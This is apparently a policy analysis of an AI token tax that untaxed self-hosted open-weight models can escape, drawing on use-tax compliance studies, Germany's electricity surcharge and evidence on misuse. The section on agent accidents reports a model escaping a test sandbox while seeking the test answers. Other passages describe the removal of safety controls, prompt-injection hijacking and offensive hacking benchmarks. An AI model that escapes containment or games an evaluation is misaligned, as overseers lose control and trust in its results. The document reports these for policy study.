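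A test based on total pay would wrongly tax the insurer that lost customers and miss the one that grew without hiring. A test based on pay per claim would treat all three insurers correctly, but it would also count savings from better ordinary software or simpler claims. According to PolicyRisk, the Treasury would write the detailed rules with the Commerce and Labor departments, so officials may end up choosing the test.

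Other bills could supply some evidence. Osmonbekov reports that Representative Sara Jacobs, a co-sponsor of H.R. 10044, also co-introduced a bill requiring large employers to disclose AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. A bipartisan Senate bill would have the government track layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. But if the government used these disclosures to set taxes, employers would have a reason to blame layoffs on weak demand, which could make the disclosures less useful for research.

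The condition may also miss a good deal of displacement. If a company cancels a contract with an outside call centre, that reduces the supplier's workforce costs rather than its own. A new insurer that starts with ten clerks and a model has no earlier wage bill to compare. Pay cuts and shorter hours reduce workforce costs but are harder to trace to a model than layoffs. The bill's sponsors seem aware of such effects, since PolicyRisk's summary includes a Bureau of Labor Statistics study of lower pay, fewer hours and more temporary work.

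API providers would owe tax on all their sales, whether or not their customers cut jobs. Companies that run their own copy of a model would owe it only if they cut jobs, so an insurer that was hiring could avoid the tax by self-hosting. The condition narrows the advantage of self-hosting only for companies that are cutting jobs.

The tax would be small for those companies. The insurer with one server would owe about $5,000 a year at the 2% rate, and it would save $2.4 million in wages by replacing 40 clerks. The tax wouldn't change its decision to replace them, and a dispute about why the clerks left could easily cost both sides more than $5,000.

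A rule about jobs is also unrelated to misuse or accidents. A fraudster working alone has no workforce costs to reduce. If a hospital's self-hosted model misreads a dose, the patient suffers the same harm whether or not the hospital has cut staff. Dropping the jobs condition would bring the hospital into the tax, but taxing the fraudster would still depend on the fraudster filing a return.

### How many people declare such taxes

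The Washington State Department of Revenue's *2018 Compliance Study* (2018) drew on audits of a random sample of registered businesses. The businesses had failed to report 14.9% of the use tax they owed on their own purchases, about 17 times the rate for the sales tax they had charged customers (0.9%).

The gap also appears in two earlier reports, the Washington State Department of Revenue's *2005 Compliance Study* (2005) and *2010 Compliance Study* (2010). Across the four rounds of audits they report, unreported use tax ranged from 19.5% to 27.9%, while unreported sales tax never exceeded 1.7%. These figures include honest mistakes but leave out businesses that never registered, so the true gap is larger.

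On this evidence, a tax on self-hosting might collect about 75% to 85% of what registered companies owed. That is probably optimistic, because use tax auditors can look for a supplier's invoice, and self-hosted tokens don't have one.

In the Washington audits, companies with more than $50 million in gross income accounted for half of the underpaid use tax that auditors found, and the study's averages imply that there were only about 2,200 of these companies. This suggests that audits of self-hosters could focus on the largest ones, which would be similarly manageable.

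Individuals declare much less use tax. In 2012, 27 states let people report it on their income tax returns, and Manzi found that 1.9% of returns included any, with an average of $77. The 1.9% isn't a compliance rate, since some people owed nothing, but online shopping was already common and many sellers didn't collect sales tax.

The share of returns that declared some tax ranged from 0.2% in Mississippi and Rhode Island to 10.2% in Maine, a difference too large for shopping habits to explain. Until 1999, Maine had assumed that people who left the line blank owed some tax, and Manzi thinks this may still have been affecting behaviour. Making the tax easier to declare helps a little. In states that offered a table for estimating the tax from income, 2.2% of returns declared some, compared with 1.3% elsewhere. Rhode Island once sent letters about the tax to 15,000 people who had reported none,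 but didn't try again because of the bad publicity.

### Germany's surcharge on self-consumed electricity

Germany spent years trying to charge people for electricity they generated and used themselves. Until 2022, electricity bills there included a surcharge that paid for renewable energy subsidies. According to Goeken's legal dissertation on self-generation, the surcharge originally applied to the sale of power, so companies that generated their own escaped it. Self-hosters escape a tax on API sales in the same way.

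The incentive was much stronger than the one a 2% tax would create. In 2021 the surcharge was 6.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a factory that used 10 million kilowatt-hours a year could save €650,000. *Spotlight on Germany* (2022), a briefing by the law firm CMS, describes avoiding the surcharge and other levies as an important reason for industrial companies to supply their own electricity.

In August 2014, Germany extended the surcharge to new self-generation systems of 10 kilowatts or more, according to the business associations DIHK and Bundesverband Solarwirtschaft. Existing plants kept their privileges, and new renewable ones paid a reduced rate. Goeken finds that, because of the exemptions, most self-consumed power remained privileged after the reform. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that consumers should share the costs fairly but that the rules should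 also respect investments people had made in good faith, Energia.gr reports. AI self-hosters who had bought servers before a tax began would likewise argue that their good-faith investments should be exempt.

The largest dispute was over who counted as a self-supplier. Some companies leased a "slice" of a distant power station and claimed its output was their own. Schwintowski and Sauer point out that the law did not define self-generation. Members of parliament cited press reports that dozens of companies might have wrongly avoided tens of billions of euros. The German government said in its reply, *Berichte über Milliarden-Amnestie für Scheibenpacht-Modelle bei EEG-Umlage*, that it had no figures on how much electricity was involved and knew of two court decisions, which had reached opposite conclusions. In a 2017 law, parliament let some of these companies refuse to pay old claims, and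 it later allowed them to settle with the grid operators.

An API provider could lease each customer a fiftieth of a server and call the result self-hosting. If self-hosting were exempt or taxed more lightly, many providers probably would. The law would need a test to distinguish a real self-hoster from a customer with an unusual contract. The test could depend on who controls the machine and who pays for it when it is idle.

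Small systems caused a different problem, because charging them took a lot of work and raised very little money. A household that used 3,000 kilowatt-hours generated on its own roof would have owed €78 a year at 40% of the full rate, the usual reduced rate for renewable systems. Germany later raised the exemption from 10 kilowatts to 30, for systems producing up to 30 megawatt-hours a year, according to pv magazine's *Germany introduces new renewable energy law* (2020).

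The regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, still needed one guide to explain self-supply (*Leitfaden zur Eigenversorgung*, 2016) and another to explain measurement (*Leitfaden zum Messen und Schätzen bei EEG-Umlagepflichten*, 2020). It also had to decide whether people who share a flat count as a single consumer, and concluded that they generally do, even if they aren't related (Bundesnetzagentur, 2019).

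The surcharge fell to zero in July 2022, and the government then abolished it and paid for the subsidies from a public fund instead. The change was part of a package to relieve consumers of high energy costs, so it doesn't show that charging self-consumption had failed. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung des Ausschusses für Klimaschutz und Energie* (2022), ending the billing of the surcharge would save businesses €4.1 million a year in paperwork, a modest sum that covers all billing, not only self-supply. But Germany also stopped applying two other surcharges to self-consumed power. According to the Bundesregierung's *We’re tripling the speed of the expansion of renewable energies*, these now apply only to electricity from the public grid, where there is already a meter and a bill.

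Electricity from home solar panels should be easier to charge for than AI run on a personal laptop. Owners of solar panels have to register them, and an ordinary meter can measure what they produce. People can run a model on a laptop without registering or metering it.

### Phones, laptops and private homes

At the rates now before Congress, private users would owe almost nothing. The table uses the light and heavy users from the estimates of the untaxed share, Menlo Ventures' average open-weight price of $0.13 per million tokens, and the two corrective rates from the example of catastrophic risk:

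| Tokens a day on a personal device | 2% of market value | 56 cents per million | $5.56 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $0.01 a year | $2 a year | $20 a year |
| 250,000 | $0.24 a year | $51 a year | $507 a year |

Even with 100 million heavy users, a 2% tax would raise only $24 million a year if all of them declared it. If 1.9% did, the state would receive about $450,000, which might not cover the cost of collecting it.

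Minnesota's use tax faces the same problem. Manzi reports that states have long considered use tax on individuals impractical to enforce, because people owe small amounts on many purchases and keep no records. Minnesota therefore exempts people who buy less than $770 of untaxed goods a year, which was worth $50 in tax when the exemption began in 1997. The state estimated then that it was giving up only about $100,000 a year. TaxSlayer's *Do I Owe Minnesota Use Tax*, a help page for tax filers, still lists the $770 limit.

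At a corrective tax of $5.56 per million tokens, a heavy user would owe enough to be worth collecting, but the state would have to measure that person's use. It could require phones and computers to count tokens and report the total. Since owners can run a model with any program they like, a reliable counter would have to block programs the state hadn't approved. Even a monthly total would reveal something about a person's habits, and a report that included the model's name might show that someone was using one trained for medical or legal questions. Many people run models at home to keep such questions private.

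This monitoring would also mostly affect people who do little or no harm to others, since they account for nearly all private use. The few who do serious harm have the strongest reasons to hide their use. Many American states have required drug dealers to buy tax stamps for their goods, but few dealers bought any, and the laws were used mainly to tax dealers after they were arrested. A tax on self-hosted AI might be useful against fraudsters in the same way, but only after the police had caught them for another offense.

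A flat annual fee would avoid monitoring. Michigan, for example, provides a table suggesting a use tax of 0.08% of income for people who haven't kept records of their purchases. But like a hardware levy, such a fee wouldn't discourage use, and households that never run a model would pay it too.

The case for exempting private use therefore seems strong for any tax likely to pass soon. The exemption should depend on what people use the model for, not on the device. Otherwise, an employer could have 10,000 staff each process 100,000 tokens a day on a laptop, or about 30 billion a month in total, and owe no tax. Minnesota's $770 exemption is similarly limited to items for personal use.

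Tom Steyer's campaign made a similar distinction when a spokesperson told Bloomberg Tax that his proposed token tax for California would apply to "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers". That wording could include a big insurer that runs its own model. But the proposal itself referred to data that large AI companies process, and an insurer isn't an AI company, so self-hosted AI might still have gone untaxed.

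### Where to set the threshold

A tax on companies would still need a minimum size, since a small office with one graphics card would owe too little to justify a return. The table shows four possible thresholds, with the 2% tax calculated at $3 per million tokens:

| Tokens a month | Monthly tax at the threshold, 2% of value | Monthly tax at the threshold, 56 cents per million | Largest example that stays below it |
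|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $0.60 | $5.60 | Heavy private user, 7.6 million |
| 1 billion | $60 | $560 | Office of 100 people using 250,000 tokens a day each, 0.8 billion |
| 10 billion | $600 | $5,600 | Insurer with one server, 7 billion |
| 1 trillion | $60,000 | $560,000 | AT&T's open models, about 0.5 trillion |

The AT&T figure is based on the assumptions that the 40% of its workloads on open models use 40% of its tokens, and that it self-hosts all of those workloads. A threshold of a trillion tokens would exempt even AT&T, one of the largest known corporate users. A threshold of 10 billion would cover AT&T and the company with ten servers but exempt the insurer with one. That seems about right for a 2% tax, because the $420 a month the insurer would owe would barely cover the cost of checking its return. A higher rate would justify a lower threshold.

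A sudden threshold also encourages companies to stay just below it. In Minnesota, someone who exceeds the $770 limit owes tax on everything, including the first $770. If a 56-cent token tax worked that way, a company whose monthly use rose from 9.9 billion tokens to 10.1 billion would go from owing nothing to owing $5,656 a month. Exempting the first 10 billion tokens for everyone would avoid the jump but reduce revenue from each larger company by up to $5,600 a month.

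To find out who is above the threshold, the authority would first need to know how many tokens each company uses. It could instead require a return from any company that owns or rents more than, say, eight accelerators, since sellers and compute providers have records of those. This would miss employers whose staff run models on their laptops, and would require returns from film studios that have accelerators but no AI use to declare.

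Any threshold based on volume would be a poor way to identify dangerous users. A fraudster who writes a million messages a month, at 300 tokens each, generates 0.3 billion tokens, less than the office of 100 people uses. Someone who wants help with a weapon might need only a few thousand tokens. A threshold low enough to include both would require nearly everyone who runs a model at home to file a return, and these two users would still be among the least likely to file.

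## How much risk escapes the tax

If only API providers paid a deployment tax, between 2% and 25% of AI use would go untaxed, probably nearer 2%. For a corrective tax, the share of harm that goes untaxed matters more than the share of use. The untaxed share of harm could be much larger than the untaxed share of use if dangerous people prefer to run their own models, or much smaller if self-hosters mostly do low-risk work such as sorting invoices.

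### Untaxed use and untaxed harm

Let s be the untaxed share of tokens, and let k be the average harm of an untaxed token divided by the average harm of a taxed one. Then

share of harm that escapes = (s × k) ÷ (s × k + 1 − s)

Suppose 10% of tokens are untaxed. If each does five times as much harm as a taxed token, about 36% of the total harm escapes the tax. If each does a tenth as much harm as a taxed token, only about 1% escapes.

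The tax may not have caused this harm, since a criminal may have been running a model at home before the tax began. Whether the tax caused the harm matters when setting the rate.

Nobody has measured k. Measuring it would require knowing how many tokens self-hosters process and how much damage they do with them, and both are mostly hidden. The evidence is better for some kinds of harm than for others.

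### Abuse imagery

The clearest sign that offenders prefer self-hosting comes from AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, describes in *Harm without limits* (2026) dark web forums whose members advise each other against cloud-based models. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use one. The members worry that a company could record what they do and trace it to them, which no company can do when they run a downloaded model on their own machines. The charity describes open-source systems as these offenders' tool of choice.

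Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. They counted 3,443 videos, up from 13 the year before. The foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that the count depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, and notes that many more open-source video models became available that year. Neither figure covers images that stay on private devices or encrypted networks, so the share that offenders make offline is unknown.

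Hosted services have plenty of abuse too. Teenagers who make fake nude pictures of their classmates generally use ready-made apps, which usually run on someone else's servers. In one Spanish case that the Internet Watch Foundation describes, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI sent about 75,000 reports of suspected child abuse material to the American clearing house, covering uploads as well as requests. But OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and can block and report the ones it catches. The harm per unit of use is almost certainly much higher among people who make this material offline.

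A tax would not deter criminals who use local models, even if it applied to them. They choose these models to stay anonymous, so adding a few per cent to the price of either local or hosted AI would not change their choice. Pricing is also the wrong approach to a crime that no government wants to allow at any price. Faivre and Cen similarly think that privacy loss and discrimination may be poor candidates for taxation because these harms violate people's rights.

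### Fraud and hacking

API providers regularly find criminals among their customers. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had used its Claude model in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. Three months later it reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases. These attackers accepted the risk of detection, presumably because Claude worked better than any model they could download at the time. Some criminals also use stolen accounts, in which case the account's owner would pay the tax.

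There is much less evidence of criminals running models themselves. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware built around a locally run open-weight model, but researchers at New York University then identified it as their own laboratory prototype. A month earlier, Ukraine's computer emergency team had described real malware that relied on a Chinese open-weight model. The malware sent its requests to a copy hosted on Hugging Face, so its operators weren't self-hosting, and a tax on API providers could have covered their use of the model.

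Counting known cases can't show whether API use or local use is riskier. An API provider can search its own records for misuse, but investigators discover misuse of a local model only if they seize the computer or find the software. Even if criminals used both equally, nearly all the known cases would involve APIs.

Tests of what the models can do are more informative. Self-hosters can remove a model's safety controls, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* points out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or incentive to do so, and the concern is a small number of highly motivated ones. The damage those few can do depends on how capable the model is.

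Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

One of AISI's tests is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave this test to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the models compare as follows:

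| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable American closed models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 for the best two |

The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target. In a separate test, models tried to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software into working attacks. The best closed models took full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

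For a criminal, though, the practical gap is smaller than these scores suggest. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities, but paying customers get the models with those safeguards on. Kimi K3 attempted every attack despite its safeguards, so a self-hoster gets all the capabilities the test measured.

The gap has also narrowed since July. K3.1 Pro, released in October, scored 81% on Moonshot's own hacking test, far above K3, even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. Each task gives the model three attempts to write a working attack on a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot did not set out to teach the model to hack. The skill improved as the company scaled up general training, and removing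 the security material reduced it only slightly.

ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It may have succeeded, since the company ranks K3.1 Pro below closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier objects that outsiders can't check this comparison because Moonshot used a private test. Curbing the model's hacking ability may also have made little difference to what a hacker can download, since Constantin reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same test.

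In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the independent tester Irregular also judged K3 substantially more reliable over long attacks than earlier open-weight models. In some runs, however, K3 did useful research but did not turn it into a working attack.

Price hardly matters to someone attempting such an attack. AISI put the cost of a full 100-million-token run on the simulated network at about $85 for two versions of Claude Opus and $46 for GLM-5.2. A 2% tax would add $1.70 to the Claude run. Even the corrective rate of $5.56 per million tokens, from the earlier example of catastrophic risk, would add only $556, which is little to a gang hoping for a million-dollar ransom.

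### Biological weapons

Self-hosting is more practical for somebody looking for scientific advice, who needs a few good answers, than for a hacker, who needs a strong agent and millions of tokens. In August 2025, OpenAI found that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

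The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection AI, has newer results. Reflection tested 13 open-weight models on 200 questions about routine laboratory work and troubleshooting. Each question had several statements to mark as right or wrong, and a model got credit only if it marked all of them correctly. The 13 models scored from 43.2% to 59.3%. A score of 33% is above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own fields. One of the models, gpt-oss-120b, runs on a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory.

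Reflection AI acknowledges that a high score doesn't show that the model could help someone carry out an experiment. Obtaining materials and doing the physical work may be harder than getting the information. The test does suggest that a would-be attacker would give up little basic knowledge by switching to an open-weight model.

An attacker would also have a good reason to switch to a self-hosted model, because providers of closed models look for suspicious questions about biology and may refuse to answer them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions at a much higher rate than the American models CAISI tested. CAISI left the model's own safeguards in place, so it treats the result as a lower bound on what a self-hoster could get.

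In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious hacking purpose, but none that presented the same kind of work as a technical task. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology. The effect of wording may explain why the second result looks worse. The difference hardly matters for self-hosted use, because the owner can remove the refusals.

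Attempts to make biological weapons are too rare to give a useful average harm per token. The ratio k could be close to zero for years and then become enormous after one successful attack.

### Agent accidents and very large deployments

Accidents are different, because the people responsible aren't trying to hide. A company that gives an agent access to its email and payment systems generally wants the most reliable agent it can get. The best agents use closed models, and open-weight models have so far done markedly worse on long tasks. So the agents people trust with the most responsibility are probably running through APIs or inside the companies that develop them.

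Self-hosted agents do cause incidents. In August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped a secure test environment in Britain through a configuration error and reached the internet, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). Constantin adds that the model was looking for the test answers. Nobody was directly harmed. If the escape had happened on a company's own servers, no outside provider could have noticed it or stopped the model.

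Outsiders can also hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an email or document that it reads. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than American closed ones. So each self-hosted agent may be somewhat more accident-prone, though it can usually do less damage. The second effect seems likely to be larger for now, though this is hard to judge.

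Some harms need scale, such as flooding a country's political debate with messages, or thousands of agents acting together in ways their owner didn't intend. Hardware limits who can cause these harms alone. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, so just storing them in memory would take 18 H100 accelerators. Smaller models need less memory, but running many agents still takes a lot of computing. If 10,000 agents each wrote 30 tokens a second, they would fill 90 of the $24-an-hour servers in the break-even example. Renting those servers would cost about $1.6 million a month, enough that any compute provider would notice the customer.

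States and big companies could afford this. But a state's intelligence service won't pay a foreign government's token tax no matter where it runs its models, and tax authorities can audit big companies that self-host. Large deployments by private people at home are not a realistic concern at present.

### Rough ratios for each harm

The evidence thus has two reasonable readings. One is that self-hosting attracts people who want to avoid monitoring, so untaxed use is unusually likely to be malicious. The other is that the most capable models mostly can't be downloaded, so the worst outcomes will come from taxed use or from AI companies' own research. The first reading fits abuse imagery well, while the second fits agent accidents and, for a few months after each new closed model appears, hacking.

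The ratios in this table are guesses meant to show how the readings combine with the range for the untaxed share:

| Harm | Assumed harm per untaxed token, relative to a taxed one | Harm that escapes if 2% of use is untaxed | If 25% is untaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse imagery | 50 | 51% | 94% |
| Biological weapons | 5 | 9% | 63% |
| Hacking and fraud | 3 | 6% | 50% |
| Lost jobs | 1 | 2% | 25% |
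| Agent accidents | 0.3 | 0.6% | 9% |

The ratio for job losses is one, because a clerk is out of work whether the employer bought the tokens or generated them itself. If anything, the ratio should be lower, because weaker models replace fewer people. A tax meant to slow job losses would therefore leave only a modest gap, at least until it began to push employers into self-hosting.

The figures for hacking and biology could change quickly. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded. Once open-weight models catch up with those two, the ratio for hacking will probably rise, because self-hosters will have the same abilities without the monitoring.

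### The best tax when a substitute is untaxed

The ratios describe use that is already untaxed. To set a tax rate, a government also needs to know what happens to the use that the tax drives away.

Let h_T be the harm from a unit of taxed use, h_U the harm from a unit of untaxed use, and D the diversion ratio. Suppose the government raises the tax t just enough to remove one more unit of taxed use. Three things change:

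- Society avoids h_T of harm.
- The user loses a benefit worth t. Someone who stops at this point valued the unit at its price plus the tax, which is t more than it cost to supply. Someone who switches to self-hosting at this point puts up with t more in expense or trouble than the API would have cost without the tax.
- Untaxed use rises by D units, which do D × h_U of harm.

The net gain is h_T − t − D × h_U. The government should keep raising the tax until this falls to zero, which gives

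t = h_T − D × h_U

If nobody switches, D is zero and the best tax equals the harm per unit, as in an ordinary corrective tax. Suppose taxed use does $1 of harm per unit and untaxed use does $3. If D is 0.2, a tax that cuts taxed use by 100 units avoids $100 of harm but adds 20 untaxed units, which do $60. The net reduction is $40, or $0.40 per unit removed, so the best tax is $0.40 per unit. If D is 0.4, the same cut adds 40 untaxed units, which do $120 of harm, more than the $100 avoided. Any positive tax then makes things worse, and the best tax is −$0.20 per unit, which is a subsidy.

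The tax is worth having only if D is less than h_T ÷ h_U, or one third in this example. The table gives the best tax for other values when h_T is $1:

| Harm per untaxed unit | D = 0.1 | D = 0.2 | D = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.99 | $0.98 | $0.96 |
| $1 | $0.90 | $0.80 | $0.60 |
| $3 | $0.70 | $0.40 | −$0.20 |
| $10 | $0.00 | −$1.00 | −$3.00 |

Economists were studying this kind of problem by the 1970s. Peter Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, derived the best single tax when some people's use does more harm than others'. Jerry Green and Eytan Sheshinski (1976), in *Direct versus Indirect Remedies for Externalities*, studied when a government should also tax or subsidize related goods. The formula above is a very simple case, with one taxed good and one substitute that the government can't tax.

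The formula for the best tax assumes that API prices equal costs before tax, that providers pass on the whole tax, and that harm per unit doesn't change as use grows. It also assumes that users judge their own benefits correctly and that a dollar of tax revenue is worth no more than the dollar the taxpayer gave up. If the state badly needs the money, the best tax is higher than the formula suggests.

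The formula also assumes that self-hosters pay nothing. If they pay some tax of their own, t_U per unit, perhaps on rented machine time, it becomes

t = h_T − D × (h_U − t_U)

In the example with D at 0.4, a $1 tax on self-hosting raises the best tax on API use from −$0.20 to $0.20. Even an incomplete charge on self-hosting can therefore make a tax on API use worthwhile. A release charge or a levy on chips is harder to represent as t_U, because it doesn't raise the cost of generating another token.

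h_U should measure the harm from the self-hosted use that the tax creates, which could be very different from the average for existing self-hosters. The people who share abuse imagery on the dark web already run models offline. The first to switch because of a small tax would be companies with large, steady workloads, such as AT&T, and their use is probably no more harmful on their own servers than on an API. Suppose existing self-hosters do $5 of harm per unit, those who switch do $1, and D is 0.25. A government that used the average for existing self-hosters would calculate a best tax of −$0.25 and abandon the idea, when the correct figure is $0.75.

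So a tax can miss most of the harm from a given kind of misuse and still not make it worse. The risk of making it worse grows with the tax rate, because a high tax also gives fraudsters and careless users on APIs a reason to leave. Once they left, the provider would no longer monitor them, so h_U for them would exceed h_T. The formula also leaves out a slower effect. If thousands of companies start to self-host, they will pay for better open-weight models and easier software, which criminals can also use.

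### When a few users do most of the harm

Averages are also misleading because harm from AI is likely to be very uneven. Suppose 1,000 self-hosters each process a billion tokens a month. If 999 of them do $10 of harm each and one runs a fraud that costs its victims $1 million, the average harm is about $1.01 per million tokens.

Now suppose the state can tax all of them at that rate, so each owes about $1,010 a month. The ordinary users pay about 100 times the harm they do, while the fraudster pays about a thousandth of the harm he does and continues the fraud. If the tax makes 100 ordinary users stop using AI, total use falls by 10% but total harm falls by only 0.1%.

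Diamond showed that the best uniform tax in this case is an average of the harm each user does, weighted by how much each would cut back in response to the tax. If the fraudster wouldn't cut back at all, the $1 million gets no weight, and the best tax equals the ordinary users' harm of one cent per million tokens. The same reasoning applies to API customers, so even a perfectly collected deployment tax is a weak tool against crime.

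The corrective rates of 56 cents and $5.56 per million tokens spread the expected cost of a catastrophe over all use, so they are probably much too high if a few determined people cause most of the risk. They make more sense if the risk grows with total AI use, as it might with accidents or with agents that escape human control, because ordinary users would then contribute to the risk and could reduce it by using less.

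### Measures that don't depend on a sale

Governments and developers have other options for dealing with users whom a tax can't reach or wouldn't deter. Most of these options work either before a model's release or later, when the user needs something besides the model.

Before release, developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shared filters for content relevant to biological and chemical weapons and for abuse images. Experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that filtering works poorly for hacking, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. It may work better for biology, where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a study in which a model that had learned nothing about biological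 threats could still answer questions about them once researchers gave it a paper or textbook containing the answers.

Users can also retrain the model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering the training data of open biological models slows or deters misuse but doesn't block it. Slowing misuse is still useful because many would-be offenders give up easily. The *Singapore Consensus* also prioritizes methods that remove knowledge so thoroughly that later training can't easily restore it, and tests of whether those methods worked.

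Governments can test models before the weights are released, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3. Their assessment appeared on 23 July 2026, and Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July. The assessment gave defenders some warning, but neither government had the power to stop the release.

Developers can set their own conditions for publishing, but the outcome depends heavily on which models they use for comparison. Moonshot compares its models with the best closed ones. Reflection AI rated its Beam model's effect on risk as "Limited" partly because the model doesn't materially expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. If every publisher compares its models with the others' models, risk could rise in small steps past a level that none of them would have accepted at the start.

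Criminal law can apply to AI use at home that a tax return can't capture. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British bill that was close to becoming law in March 2026 would make it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI model designed to produce child abuse images. The EU was negotiating a similar rule. American federal law had no specific offence for such models, and a district court had found that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated images. Enforcing these laws depends on finding the offender, but investigators can use other evidence, such as payments and messages, without counting tokens.

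In October 2026, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. ChinaTechNews reports that the draft was open for public comment. The proposal could matter a lot for American self-hosters if China treated publishing a capable general model as an export, but the ban seems aimed at specialised tools.

Other measures act on what a criminal needs besides the model. Someone who wants to make a pathogen may have to order synthetic DNA, so the *Singapore Consensus* recommends that suppliers worldwide screen their orders. People who sell abuse images need websites and messaging services, which can detect and remove the files. The *Consensus* considers the science here comparatively mature and says the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. Banks can stop a fraudulent transfer without knowing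 which model wrote the message that led to it.

The main defence against hacking is to fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to improve their basic security and to use AI for defence. Open-weight models can help with this. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations inspect their own code, including old systems that rarely get a security review. A tax or ban that made those models scarce would hurt defenders as well as attackers.

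A tax on API use could pay for all this. Faivre and Cen list funding oversight as one of three main reasons to tax AI, alongside correcting harm and redistributing gains. At the prices and volumes in Menlo Ventures' survey, a 2% tax would raise roughly $2 billion a year. Spending even a small part of that on DNA screening, software repairs and police investigators would probably do more about dangerous self-hosters than any attempt to tax them.
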